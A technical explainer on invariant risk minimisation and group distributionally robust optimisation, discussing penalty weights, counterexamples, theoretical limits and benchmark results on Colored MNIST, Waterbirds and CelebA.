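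The table also helps to explain why IRMv1 needs such a large $\lambda$. The two training environments are similar, so the gradients that distinguish ERM's solution from an invariant one are small, and squaring makes them smaller still (0.042 becomes 0.0018). Minimising the IRMv1 objective for this two-bit problem still gives colour a coefficient of about 0.1 when $\lambda$ is 1,000, and about 0.01 when $\lambda$ is 10,000. If the environments differed more, a smaller $\lambda$ would be enough.

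### How many environments does it take?

Two environments were enough in these examples, but the general guarantee that Arjovsky and colleagues proved asks for many more. It covers linear models. The label depends linearly on hidden variables $Z_1$, plus noise that is independent of $Z_1$. The model doesn't see $Z_1$ directly. It sees $d$ numbers that mix $Z_1$ with other variables $Z_2$, which may be correlated with $Z_1$ and with the noise in any way, as $X_2$ was in the regression example. Suppose that the representation keeps $r$ independent directions out of the $d$. If the number of training environments is greater than

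$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

and they lie in what the theorem calls linear general position, then a predictor that is invariant in training is invariant in every environment of this kind.

General position means roughly that the environments differ in enough independent ways for each to contribute an equation that rules out some of the remaining false solutions. Two random halves of one dataset would not qualify, because they have the same distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues show that the condition is otherwise easy to meet, because almost no sets of input covariances violate it.

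The requirement on the number of environments is harder to meet. With 20 inputs and a representation that keeps 10 directions, the theorem requires at least 13, but Arjovsky and colleagues used three in a simulation of that size. The simulation enlarged the regression example, replacing $X_1$ and $X_2$ with ten variables each. They ran it in eight variants, some with a hidden common cause and some with the inputs scrambled together, with 1,000 samples per environment. IRM recovered the true coefficients more accurately than ERM in all eight variants, and in most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller. Invariant causal prediction rejected most of the variables, including true causes.

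Arjovsky and colleagues call their own theorem pessimistic for this reason. They conjecture that two environments are enough when only the causal representation could make the average label match in both. They could not prove a version of the theorem for nonlinear models such as neural networks. Kamath and colleagues point out that the theorem does not cover even the two-bit problem, because flipping a label is not the same as adding independent noise to it. The evidence for IRM on images is therefore experimental.

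### The Colored MNIST result

In the main experiment, on the original Colored MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues reported these accuracies:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

Another version of the paper gives slightly different scores, 86.6% and 14.6% for ERM and 70.9% and 66.1% for IRM.

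IRM's accuracy was almost 17 points lower than ERM's in training but almost 50 points higher at test. IRM was not fully invariant, since its accuracy still fell four points between training and test, while the grayscale model's fell by almost none. Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted how often the label was 1 at each level of the model's output. The curves from the three environments lay much closer together for IRM than for ERM, but they separated at the extremes. The researchers suspect that there were too few examples there to estimate the differences well.

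They trained IRM networks with random hyperparameters and kept the one whose lowest accuracy across the training and test environments was highest, according to Kamath and colleagues. This is oracle selection, meaning that the choice used data from the test environment. They set ERM's hyperparameters arbitrarily, but better ones would hardly have improved its test accuracy, since following colour is the most accurate rule for its training data. IRM's 66.9% relied on test data that a real user would not have.

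Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison without that help, using the squared loss and 100 random settings for each method. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM across the settings. But the IRMv1 network that did best on the training objective had a notably higher test loss than always predicting 0. Some of the 100 IRMv1 networks were good, but selecting on the training data did not find them.

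### A late and very large penalty

The search tried 50 random combinations of settings, and the best one was unusual. Ramé and colleagues, who reused the code, list its settings: a small fully connected network with 390 units per hidden layer, a learning rate of about 0.0005 and 501 epochs of training. The penalty weight stays low until epoch 190 and then jumps to about 91,257. Large weights are also common in other work with IRM. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) kept the jump after 190 steps and chose the weight from four values between 10,000 and 100,000. In Arjovsky and colleagues' sample code for the regression example, the penalty counts 100,000 times as much as the error.

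For most of the first 190 epochs, then, the network trains more or less as it would under ERM. The two-bit problem suggests why IRM needs this phase. Always predicting 0 has no penalty, and neither does the shape predictor $0.5X_1$, but the predictors on the straight line between them do. Halfway along, at $0.25X_1$, the penalties from the two environments add up to 0.0078. Multiplied by 91,257, this is about 713, while moving all the way from 0 to $0.5X_1$ would reduce the summed loss by only 0.25. If a network starts with outputs near zero and the full penalty in place, the penalty is likely to keep them there. The real experiment used a different loss and a much larger model, so these numbers are only a guide to the size of the obstacle.

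Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), the last two of whom co-invented IRM, tested how the timing of the penalty affects IRMv1 and eight related methods in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*. They used Colored MNIST and tried five penalty weights for each method. All nine methods failed at every setting when training started from random weights with the penalty on. IRMv1 scored 54.0% at test, barely above guessing. It reached 68.9% after a period of ERM training, compared with 72.1% for a network trained on images without colour. The length of that period had an erratic effect, and too much ERM training could lower the final score by more than 20%. The researchers chose the settings using the test scores, so the 68.9% is a favourable figure.

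Zhang and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, starting with a network that had already learned the correct solution from digits without colour. They used the methods to continue training it on the coloured digits, with the largest penalty weight in their search. Test accuracy gradually fell as the networks began to use colour. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the penalties are too strong for reliable optimisation, yet too weak to keep a model at the correct solution. They acknowledge that the constraint itself may have false solutions, which could also explain the drift.

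A third experiment tested the IRM objective separately from the difficulty of optimising it. Zhang and colleagues built a representation in two rounds, where the second had to find features that the first had missed. They then froze the representation and trained only a classifier on top. With the same features, IRMv1 scored 69.9% at test and ERM 35.6%. So when both kinds of feature are available from the start, the IRM penalty does make the model rely more on shape than on colour. Much of the difficulty is in getting a network to learn the features while the penalty is applied.

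### When the inventors expect ERM to be enough

Arjovsky and colleagues did not present IRM as a general replacement for ERM. Their paper ends with a dialogue between two fictional graduate students, Eric and Irma, who work out when ERM should succeed.

Their first case is data labelled by people. When annotators label what they see in a picture, the picture causes the label. If they all follow nearly the same rule, the link between the whole image and its label is stable across environments, and ERM has a good chance of learning it. The students contrast this with an X-ray labelled from a biopsy of the same patient. Here the image doesn't cause the label, so the link between them may change from one hospital to another.

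The second is the realisable case, where some model in the class being searched makes no errors in any environment. That model is the best one in every environment, so minimising training error and searching for invariance both aim to find it. ERM may need data from many environments to reach it, since a model that makes no errors in a few can still be relying on a shortcut.

Eric and Irma also advise against a strong penalty when the model is too simple for the task. If $Y = X^2$ and the model can only fit straight lines through the origin, the only invariant predictor is 0, even though $X$ is the sole cause of $Y$. They would use cross-validation to reduce the penalty and fall back on ERM.

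By this reasoning, the cows and camels that motivate the paper are not an ideal case for IRM. People label such photographs and can nearly always identify the animal, so training on pictures from enough places might fix the problem without a new objective. Colored MNIST, by contrast, deliberately includes label noise that makes zero error impossible. When Ramé and colleagues removed that noise and kept the hyperparameters tuned for IRM, ERM overtook IRM, with a test accuracy of 91.8% against 82.2%.

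## When does the invariance penalty choose the wrong predictor?

In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, the IRMv1 penalty rules out every predictor that uses colour, except at certain noise levels where Kamath and colleagues found one that it does not rule out.

They describe an environment by two error rates, the first for the shape and the second for the colour. The training environments in the original problem are (0.25, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.1). In their counterexample they are (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25), so the shape is right 90% of the time and is the better feature in both. The test environment is (0.1, 0.9). They compare ERM with the full IRM principle, which allows any function as the classifier, and with the linear form of IRM, in which the classifier is a single number. IRMv1 approaches the linear form as its penalty weight $\lambda$ grows.

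| Predictor | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Loss, colour 80% right | Loss, colour 75% right | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Linear IRM relies on colour more than ERM does. Shape still always outweighs colour in the first three predictors, so they give the same yes-or-no answers and are all right 90% of the time at test, but they differ in confidence. When shape and colour disagree, as they do in 82% of test cases, shape is right nearly 99% of the time, yet linear IRM's output is only 0.29 on a scale where 1 means certainty. The failure would matter only to someone who acts on the model's probabilities rather than just its predicted class.

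### Errors that cancel

A short calculation shows how the false solution arises. Write the predictor as $aX_1 + bX_2$, with weight $a$ on the shape and $b$ on the colour. Let $s$ be the average of $X_1Y$, which is 0.8 here, and $c$ the average of $X_2Y$, which is 0.6 in one training environment and 0.5 in the other. The gradient in the penalty is then

$$a^2 + b^2 - sa + cb\,(2sa - 1)$$

Only $c$ changes between environments, so the gradient can be zero in both only if $b(2sa - 1) = 0$. Either $b = 0$, which gives the shape predictor (or always 0), or $a = 1/(2s) = 0.625$, which requires $b^2 = \frac{1}{2} - 1/(4s^2)$ and so $b = \pm 0.33$. The second solution exists only if $s$ is above about 0.71, which means the shape is right more than about 85% of the time. In the original Colored MNIST, the problem that established IRM's reputation, the shape is right 75% of the time, so this false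 solution does not exist. Kamath and colleagues credit Léon Bottou with the analysis of when such solutions arise.

This predictor would fail the full principle, which applies to each output value separately. In the environment where colour is right 80% of the time, when shape and colour both point to $+1$, the average label is 0.946 and the output is 0.956, which is slightly too high. When shape points to $+1$ and colour to $-1$, the average label is 0.385 and the output is 0.294, which is too low. Rescaling every output by the same number can't correct both errors, and their effects on the gradient cancel. A more flexible classifier could correct each error separately, but it would need different corrections in the other environment, where the average label is 0.5 when shape points to $+1$ and colour to $-1$.

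Adding more training environments with a colour error rate below 0.28 doesn't help, because linear IRM still chooses the same predictor. It switches to the shape predictor only if the average colour error rate is between 0.29 and 0.71. A stronger penalty doesn't help either, because raising $\lambda$ moves IRMv1 steadily from ERM's solution towards the false one.

Trained networks only partly reproduced the failure. Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks with each method on coloured digits with these noise levels. The exact calculation predicts that IRMv1 will do worse than ERM, but the two had about the same test loss. IRMv1 did lose the clear advantage it has on the original digits. The failure was more apparent in a network that processed the digit and its colour separately.

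### When the full principle fails

Two further examples concern invariance itself. In the first, Kamath and colleagues constructed environments with two features that both pass the full test. Each feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1, and the average label is always 0.3 times the feature's value, so a value of 0 gives no information about the label. The first feature has the same distribution in every environment, but the second is 0 more often in some environments than in others. Predicting from the first feature always gives a loss of 0.47, while predicting from the second gives $0.47 + 0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between −1/6 and 1/3 and is larger when the feature is 0 more often. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second feature because its training loss is lower. In other environments, that predictor's loss can rise to almost 0.5, the loss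 of always predicting 0.

Exact invariance usually disappears in finite samples, as the second example shows. Kamath and colleagues started from three environments in which linear IRM finds the shape predictor: (0.25, 0.1), (0.25, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.3). They then changed each error rate by at most 0.005 to imitate sampling error. The best weight for the shape alone became 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498 in the three environments, so no single weight was optimal in all of them, and linear IRM returned the predictor that always outputs 0. IRMv1 was robust to the noise at small values of $\lambda$, but its solution jumped abruptly to 0 at large ones. $\lambda$ has to be very large to suppress colour but must stay below the value at which this jump occurs, and Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

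### More shortcuts than environments

These examples have only two or three features, whereas a photograph may contain many shortcuts. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed a model with any number of shortcuts in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. The label is $+1$ or $-1$, and each feature equals the label times some strength, plus Gaussian noise. Core features have the same strengths in every environment, while the strengths of "environmental" features vary. The learner sees a mixture of all the features and has unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the objective, not from a shortage of examples.

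If the mixture is linear, IRM recovers the predictor that uses only core features when there are more training environments than environmental features. When there are as many environments as environmental features, or fewer, and the environments' strengths are linearly independent, the best solution to the IRM problem uses environmental features and has a lower training loss than the correct predictor.

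Suppose there are two shortcuts, background and lighting, with equal noise. The background has strength 2 in the first environment and 1 in the second, and the lighting has strength 1 in the first and 2 in the second. Their sum has strength 3 in both, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both environments, and the sum satisfies IRM's invariance condition. A third environment with strengths −1 and 1 would rule it out, because the sum has strength 0 there. In general, each environment adds one equation that the weights on the shortcuts must satisfy, and a nonzero solution exists as long as there are at least as many weights as equations.

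Arjovsky and colleagues proved only that a certain number of environments is sufficient, and that number grows with the number of inputs. Rosenfeld and colleagues relate the number needed to the number of environmental features, and prove that it is both necessary and sufficient in their model. They expect real datasets to have too few environments. In the earlier simulation, three environments were enough for ten core and ten other variables. This does not contradict their result, because the simulation was a regression whose environments differed in their noise levels, but it shows that the number needed depends on how the environments vary.

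### Nonlinear models far from the training data

Rosenfeld and colleagues also proved that a nonlinear model can satisfy the penalty almost perfectly and still behave like ERM in a new environment. The proof constructs such a model in three steps:

1. Draw balls in the space of environmental features around the class averages of each training environment, wide enough to contain nearly all the training examples.
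2. Inside the balls, predict from the core features alone.
3. Outside them, predict from all the features, with the weights that ERM would learn.

The share of training examples outside the balls shrinks exponentially with the number of environmental features. With 100 such features and one convenient choice of radius, it is at most about 4 in a million. The penalty shrinks with the square of that share, so it would stay very small even when multiplied by a very large $\lambda$. A developer would need an enormous sample to tell this model from the correct one.

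In an environment far from all the training ones, almost every example falls outside the balls. With 100 environmental features, two training environments and the same radius, the theorem guarantees that the model behaves like the ERM predictor on about 98% of test examples once the new environment's feature averages are about 34 noise standard deviations from those of every training environment, or 3.4 per feature. If the shortcuts' correlations with the label also reverse strongly enough, the model is wrong more than 95% of the time.

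This proves that a bad solution exists, but not that training would find it. As Kamath and colleagues point out, the construction also relies on environments that barely overlap, so the model can in effect memorise them. In the two-bit problem, every combination of shape and colour occurs in every environment, so there are no unfamiliar inputs on which the model could behave differently. The theorem is more relevant to cases such as X-rays from a new hospital, which may look unlike any in the training set.

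### When ERM does equally well

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* compares how many examples the two methods need under different kinds of change between environments. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between the whole input and the label does not. In the other cases the relation changes too, because some input is an effect of the label or shares a hidden cause (a confounder) with it.

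| What changes | Examples sufficient for ERM | Examples sufficient for IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2H}{\delta}$ | The larger of $\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4H}{\delta}$ and $\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}$ |
| Effect of the label, or confounder | No number is enough | $\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2H}{\delta}$ |

Here $H$ is the number of candidate models, $L$ and $L'$ are bounds on the loss and its gradient, $\nu$ is the excess loss a user will accept, $\epsilon$ is the slack allowed in the penalty, and $\delta$ is the probability of failure. Under covariate shift, both methods converge on the same correct predictor. The first IRM expression is the one that matters when the set of candidates is large enough, and with a million candidates and a 5% chance of failure, it is only 4% larger than ERM's.

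In the second row, ERM still uses the shortcut even with unlimited data, while IRM's coefficients end up within about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the correct ones. That guarantee covers linear and polynomial models and requires many environments. For polynomials of degree $p$ in $n$ inputs, the number of environments grows in proportion to $n^p$, so a quadratic relation in 20 inputs would require on the order of 400.

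The same paper tests the distinction on variants of Colored MNIST. In the covariate-shift variant, the digits were coloured at random and images were then selected so that the colour matched the label as often as in the original dataset, but the digit alone determines the label. On this variant, ERM and IRM had similar test errors with 1,000 to 60,000 training examples. IRM did better on the original dataset, on a confounded version and on a hybrid of the two. On the confounded version, IRM's error was 45% and ERM's was 70%, so IRM did much better than ERM but only slightly better than guessing.

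When a shortcut reverses at test, IRM therefore has an advantage only if the relation between the complete input and the label also changes across environments.

### An invariant feature can be hard to find

Even when the data identify the invariant feature, finding it may take too much computation. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, construct problems in which an exhaustive search succeeds with a reasonable number of examples, but no fast algorithm can succeed unless a task they assume to be hard is easy. ("Fast" means that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.)

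The assumed task is a kind of sparse recovery, in which the label depends on one hidden combination of a few inputs among many. Testing a candidate combination is easy, but there are enormously many candidates. To turn this into a problem about shortcuts, Zhou and colleagues add an input equal to the label times a strength that differs between environments, plus noise. The hidden combination is now the invariant feature, and it maximises a score that rewards predictive power and penalises changes between environments. Any fast algorithm that recovered it would also solve the sparse recovery task. The construction needs only two environments.

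The result describes the worst case and depends on an assumption. Zhou and colleagues motivate this assumption by the planted clique problem, the well-known hard problem of finding a hidden, fully connected group in a random network, but they do not derive it from that problem. The difficulty lies in finding anything other than the shortcut that predicts the label. The shortcut itself is a single input that a simple comparison of environments would reveal.

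In simulations with 20 features, four of them invariant, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. The simulations contain many features that look almost invariant, but they don't implement the theoretical construction.

Zhou and colleagues also analyse how much the environments need to differ. In a linear model with $d$ features, $k$ of them invariant, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

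$$\frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2}$$

where $E$ is the number of environments and $\gamma$ measures how much the shortcuts' behaviour varies between them. Doubling the number of environments halves the requirement, while doubling their diversity cuts it to a quarter. The formula assumes that the environments vary in every shortcut direction, so it does not remove the need for enough of them. If $\gamma$ is zero because the shortcuts behave identically everywhere, no amount of data is enough. The researchers suggest measuring how much each learned feature's correlation with the label varies between environments, and collecting more varied data if the answer is very little.

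Their image results support this advice less clearly. On a version of Colored MNIST with diverse training environments, IRM scored 84% on the worst group and ERM 76%. When the colour was equally reliable in both training environments, IRM still led by 61% to 54%. The penalty had no difference in reliability to act on there, so that seven-point lead must have another cause, which could also explain most of the eight-point lead with diverse environments.

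### Repairs and the faults they address

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, replace the gradient penalty with the variance of the losses across the $m$ training environments. Their method, V-REx, minimises

$$\sum_{e} R^e + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}(R^1, \dots, R^m)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This would fix the two-bit counterexample. The shape predictor's loss is 0.18 in both training environments, while the false solution's is 0.151 in one and 0.167 in the other, so a strong enough variance penalty selects the shape.

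V-REx is a simpler version of a worst-case objective that allows negative weights on some environments. With two environments and a minimum weight of −1, that objective equals twice the higher loss minus the lower one, so a model can improve its score by doing worse in the easier environment. If negative weights aren't allowed, the objective is just the highest loss, which is what group DRO minimises. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) explains that V-REx, the variance version, is the practical choice because it is smoother to optimise.

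Krueger and colleagues proposed V-REx mainly to address IRM's lack of protection against covariate shift. They report that it significantly outperformed IRM on modified versions of Colored MNIST and on simulated robot control, both of which combined covariate shift with a changing shortcut. They acknowledge that V-REx has a weakness when some environments are noisier than others. In Arjovsky and colleagues' regression example, the correct predictor's error is twice as large in one environment as in the other. V-REx would penalise the predictor for this difference, whereas the predictor's IRMv1 penalty is zero. The theorems of Rosenfeld and colleagues also apply to variance penalties.

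The penalty can also fail when the core features determine the label completely, as the bird does in Waterbirds if the labels are correct. A model can then fit every training environment almost perfectly while its representation still includes the background. Because the loss is near zero, the gradient penalty is also close to zero and does little to discourage this. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proved that invariance alone is insufficient for linear classification of this kind, even with strong restrictions on how the environments may shift. They add an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the representation may carry and so favours dropping a background that the classifier doesn't need. They prove that the combination overcomes key failures in this case and still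 works where IRM already did, when the core features leave some uncertainty about the label.

Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, replace IRM's fixed penalty weight, $\lambda$, with one set by a second network. That network trains to increase the penalty while the main model trains to reduce the total objective. They build on a reinterpretation of the IRM penalty as a total variation, a measure of how much a function changes over its domain. On a CelebA task in which gender was a shortcut for predicting smiling, accuracy in the worst environment rose from 74.1% with IRM to 75.6%, a smaller difference than the typical variation between runs. In house-price prediction, the worst environment's error fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Their main comparisons leave out ERM, so the improvement on IRM doesn't establish that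 either method is worth using.

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, do include ERM. They prove that if the total training loss is at most $\delta$, the squared gradient in each environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change. A large network that fits similar training environments through a shortcut can therefore have a tiny penalty. To fix this, they square each example's gradient before averaging, then penalise either the variance of the result across environments or an extrapolated worst case, as in Krueger and colleagues.

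The new penalty has a drawback when labels are noisy. In the original two-bit problem, the correct predictor $0.5X_1$ has an IRMv1 penalty of zero, but the average of its squared gradients is 0.1875. In a synthetic regression, the worst-case version reduced the error in the core features' coefficients from 0.80 to 0.22 when the training environments were fairly similar. When they were more similar still, the error fell only from 1.42 to 1.01, which is slightly worse than the error of 1 from setting all those coefficients to zero.

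Yoshida and Slavakis also trained a ResNet-18 network on four image datasets. Two have artificial colour shortcuts, PACS combines pictures in different styles, and VLCS combines pictures from different collections.

| Test accuracy | Colored MNIST | Colored FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 28.4% | 76.7% | 57.7% |
| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| With variance penalty | 68.1% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 58.4% |
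| With worst-case penalty | 66.8% | 73.5% | 72.7% | 59.0% |

The variance version scored more than three points higher than IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, where IRMv1 was already far ahead of ERM. It was still slightly behind ERM on PACS, and it beat ERM by less than a point on VLCS, where the standard deviation between runs was about two points.

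## How does group distributionally robust optimisation work, and why does it need regularisation?

Group DRO minimises the loss on the group with the highest loss instead of searching for invariant features. When Sagawa and colleagues applied it to large neural networks, it gave almost no improvement on two of their three datasets until they stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly.

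### The worst-group objective

Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the highest expected loss over a chosen set of distributions. A natural choice is every distribution close to the training data, but this set includes many implausible ones, and preparing for all of them can make a model too pessimistic. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2021) describes a case in which the method has no advantage over ERM. If closeness is measured by how much the probability of each example changes, then whichever of two classifiers does better on the training distribution also does better in the worst case.

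Sagawa and colleagues restrict the set to mixtures of the $m$ labelled groups. Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the expected loss on group $g$ of a model with parameters $\theta$, and $q_g$ for that group's share of the mixture. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_{g} q_g = 1$$

ERM minimises the same sum with the shares fixed at their training values, which gives waterbirds on land a share of 1.2%.

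The worst mixture is always a single group, because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers it averages. Suppose four groups have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.5. An equal mixture has a loss of 0.55. Moving weight from any of the first three groups to the fourth raises it, until the fourth has all the weight and the loss is 1.5. (If two groups tie for the highest loss, every mixture of those two is equally bad.) The objective therefore simplifies to

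$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

Only training requires group labels. The finished model classifies a picture of a bird without any label for the background.

### One step of the algorithm

The obvious way to minimise a maximum is to find the worst group at every step and train on that one. An earlier algorithm did this, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and adjusts the weights gradually. Each step has four parts:

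1. Pick a group at random, with equal probability for each, and draw one example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss $\ell$ on that example and multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's new weight.

Suppose four groups start with a weight of 0.25 each, the step size $\eta$ is 1, and the sampled example has a loss of 1.5. The sampled group's weight becomes $0.25 \times e^{1.5} = 1.12$, and the four weights now add up to 1.87. Dividing each weight by this total gives the sampled group 0.60 and each of the others 0.13. The model's gradient step on the example is then multiplied by 0.60. A step size of 1 makes the change easy to see, but a smaller one makes the weights less sensitive to a single example. With $\eta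 = 0.01$, the same loss would raise the weight only from 0.25 to 0.253.

Over many steps, groups with high losses gain weight while the others lose it, and the model trains harder on the high-loss groups. If all the groups reach the same loss, their weights stop drifting apart. Updating the weights takes little computation, and the running time differs from ordinary training by less than 5%.

When the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima), Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the amount by which it still exceeds that value after $T$ steps, using the average of the parameters over all the steps. The expected value of $\varepsilon_T$ is at most

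$$2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,(a^2 b^2 + c^2 \ln m)}{T}}$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradient and the loss. Four times as many steps halve the bound. It is a loose one: if all three limits equal 1, four groups need about 153,000 steps to bring it down to 0.1, and 64 groups need about 550 times as many.

The theorem does not cover neural networks, because their losses are non-convex. The theorem also concerns loss on the distribution from which the algorithm draws its examples. In practice the algorithm passes over the same training set many times, so it reduces the training loss.

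### What happens when the network fits everything

A large network can fit every training example with a loss close to zero. Every group's loss is then close to zero, so the model is nearly optimal for both ERM and group DRO. The group weights barely move, because $e^{\eta \ell}$ is close to 1 when $\ell$ is close to 0. Any remaining difference between groups is in how well the model handles new examples, which the training losses don't measure.

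Sagawa and colleagues compared the two methods under three levels of regularisation, meaning restrictions on how closely a network can fit its training data. They used ResNet-50 for the images and BERT, a pretrained language model, for MultiNLI. In the standard setting, they trained the image networks with a penalty of 0.0001 times the sum of the squared parameters, for 300 epochs (passes over the data) on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. The strong penalty was 10,000 times larger on Waterbirds and 1,000 times larger on CelebA. For early stopping, they trained the image networks for one epoch and BERT for three epochs instead of 20. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

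| Regularisation | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
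| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

With standard regularisation, group DRO and ERM scored the same on CelebA and nearly the same on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO led by almost 17 points, although both networks classified every training image correctly. Sagawa and colleagues do not mention this exception when they report no improvement in this setting. Two networks that fit the same data perfectly can still differ on new images, and the group weights influence the early part of training, before the losses vanish.

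A strong penalty prevents the network from fitting every training example. ERM can then misclassify the 56 waterbirds on land with almost no effect on its average loss, and it classified only 35.7% of its worst training group correctly. Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group, so it has to account for every group. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so group DRO's good training accuracy on the worst group carried over to new images. A stronger penalty did not help BERT, and only early stopping produced the gain on MultiNLI.

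Group DRO lost little average accuracy compared with ERM. On CelebA with the strong penalty, average test accuracy was 93.5% for group DRO and 95.8% for ERM. On Waterbirds, group DRO had the higher average, at 96.6% against 95.7%.

Comparisons within a row of the table can exaggerate group DRO's advantage, because strong regularisation lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on the image datasets. The gap on Waterbirds is 79 points with early stopping, but stopping ERM after one epoch is a poor choice for worst-group accuracy. It is fairer to compare each method at its best settings, where group DRO reaches 86.0% on Waterbirds and ERM reaches 60.0%.

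### Why the weights can stop mattering

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved a formal version of the argument about vanishing losses in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. Their theorem covers any method that trains on a weighted sum of the examples' losses, including methods like group DRO that change the weights during training. For a linear model with more parameters than training examples, the weights affect how the parameters change along the way but not the values they converge to.

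With squared error, each gradient step adds a multiple of each training input to the parameters. If training starts from zero, the parameters are therefore always a linear combination of the training inputs. When the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every label exactly, so any weighting that drives the training error to zero reaches the same parameters as ERM.

A small calculation shows the consequence for a minority group. Ten training examples have labels of $+1$ or $-1$. Each has a core feature of size 1, whose sign always matches the label, and a shortcut of size 2, whose sign matches in nine examples and is reversed in the tenth. Each also has a private feature of size $\sqrt{10}$ that no other example shares, like an accidental detail of one photograph. Training to zero error gives the core feature a weight of 0.328 and the shortcut 0.215, no matter how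 much the tenth example is upweighted. On a new example with a reversed shortcut, the output multiplied by the correct label is $0.328 - 2 \times 0.215 = -0.102$, so the model misclassifies it. The model classifies the tenth training example correctly only because it has memorised that example's private feature.

Zhai and colleagues tested the theorem on six MNIST images, five zeros and a one, using a linear model with 784 parameters. ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. A small weight penalty did not change this, because the training losses still went to zero. With a penalty 100 times larger, the training losses stayed above zero and the three methods reached different solutions.

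They extended the result to very wide neural networks trained with squared error. If a regularised network's training loss still falls below $\epsilon$, its outputs differ from those of unregularised ERM by an amount of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The example weights can therefore make a real difference only if regularisation is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. For classification with the usual logistic loss, the parameters of a linear model grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the classifier with the largest margin between the classes, regardless of the example weights. *Contextures* (2025) restates the conclusion that reweighting cannot improve on ERM because the two produce models that are too similar.

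The theorem applies only to linear or extremely wide models trained for a very long time, limits that Zhai and colleagues acknowledge, so it does not cover early stopping. The 17-point gap on Waterbirds suggests that an ordinary pretrained network may not behave like the limiting case even after 300 epochs. Still, the theorem explains why group DRO's gains are so sensitive to regularisation. As another remedy, Zhai and colleagues mention replacing the logistic loss with one that falls more slowly as the model becomes confident, so that the weights still affect the final direction.

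### Adjusting for small groups and noisy groups

Equal training losses do not guarantee equal test losses, because a network memorises a small group more easily. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, group DRO's accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test on the smallest group but by only 1.0 point on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding a term that depends on the number of training examples $n_g$ in each group:

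$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \left\{ \hat{L}_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

Here $\hat{L}_g$ is the group's training loss and $C$ is a constant to tune. With $C = 2$, the added term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. The algorithm therefore treats the two groups' losses as equal when the small group's training loss is 0.23 lower. In ERM the same term would be a constant with no effect on training.

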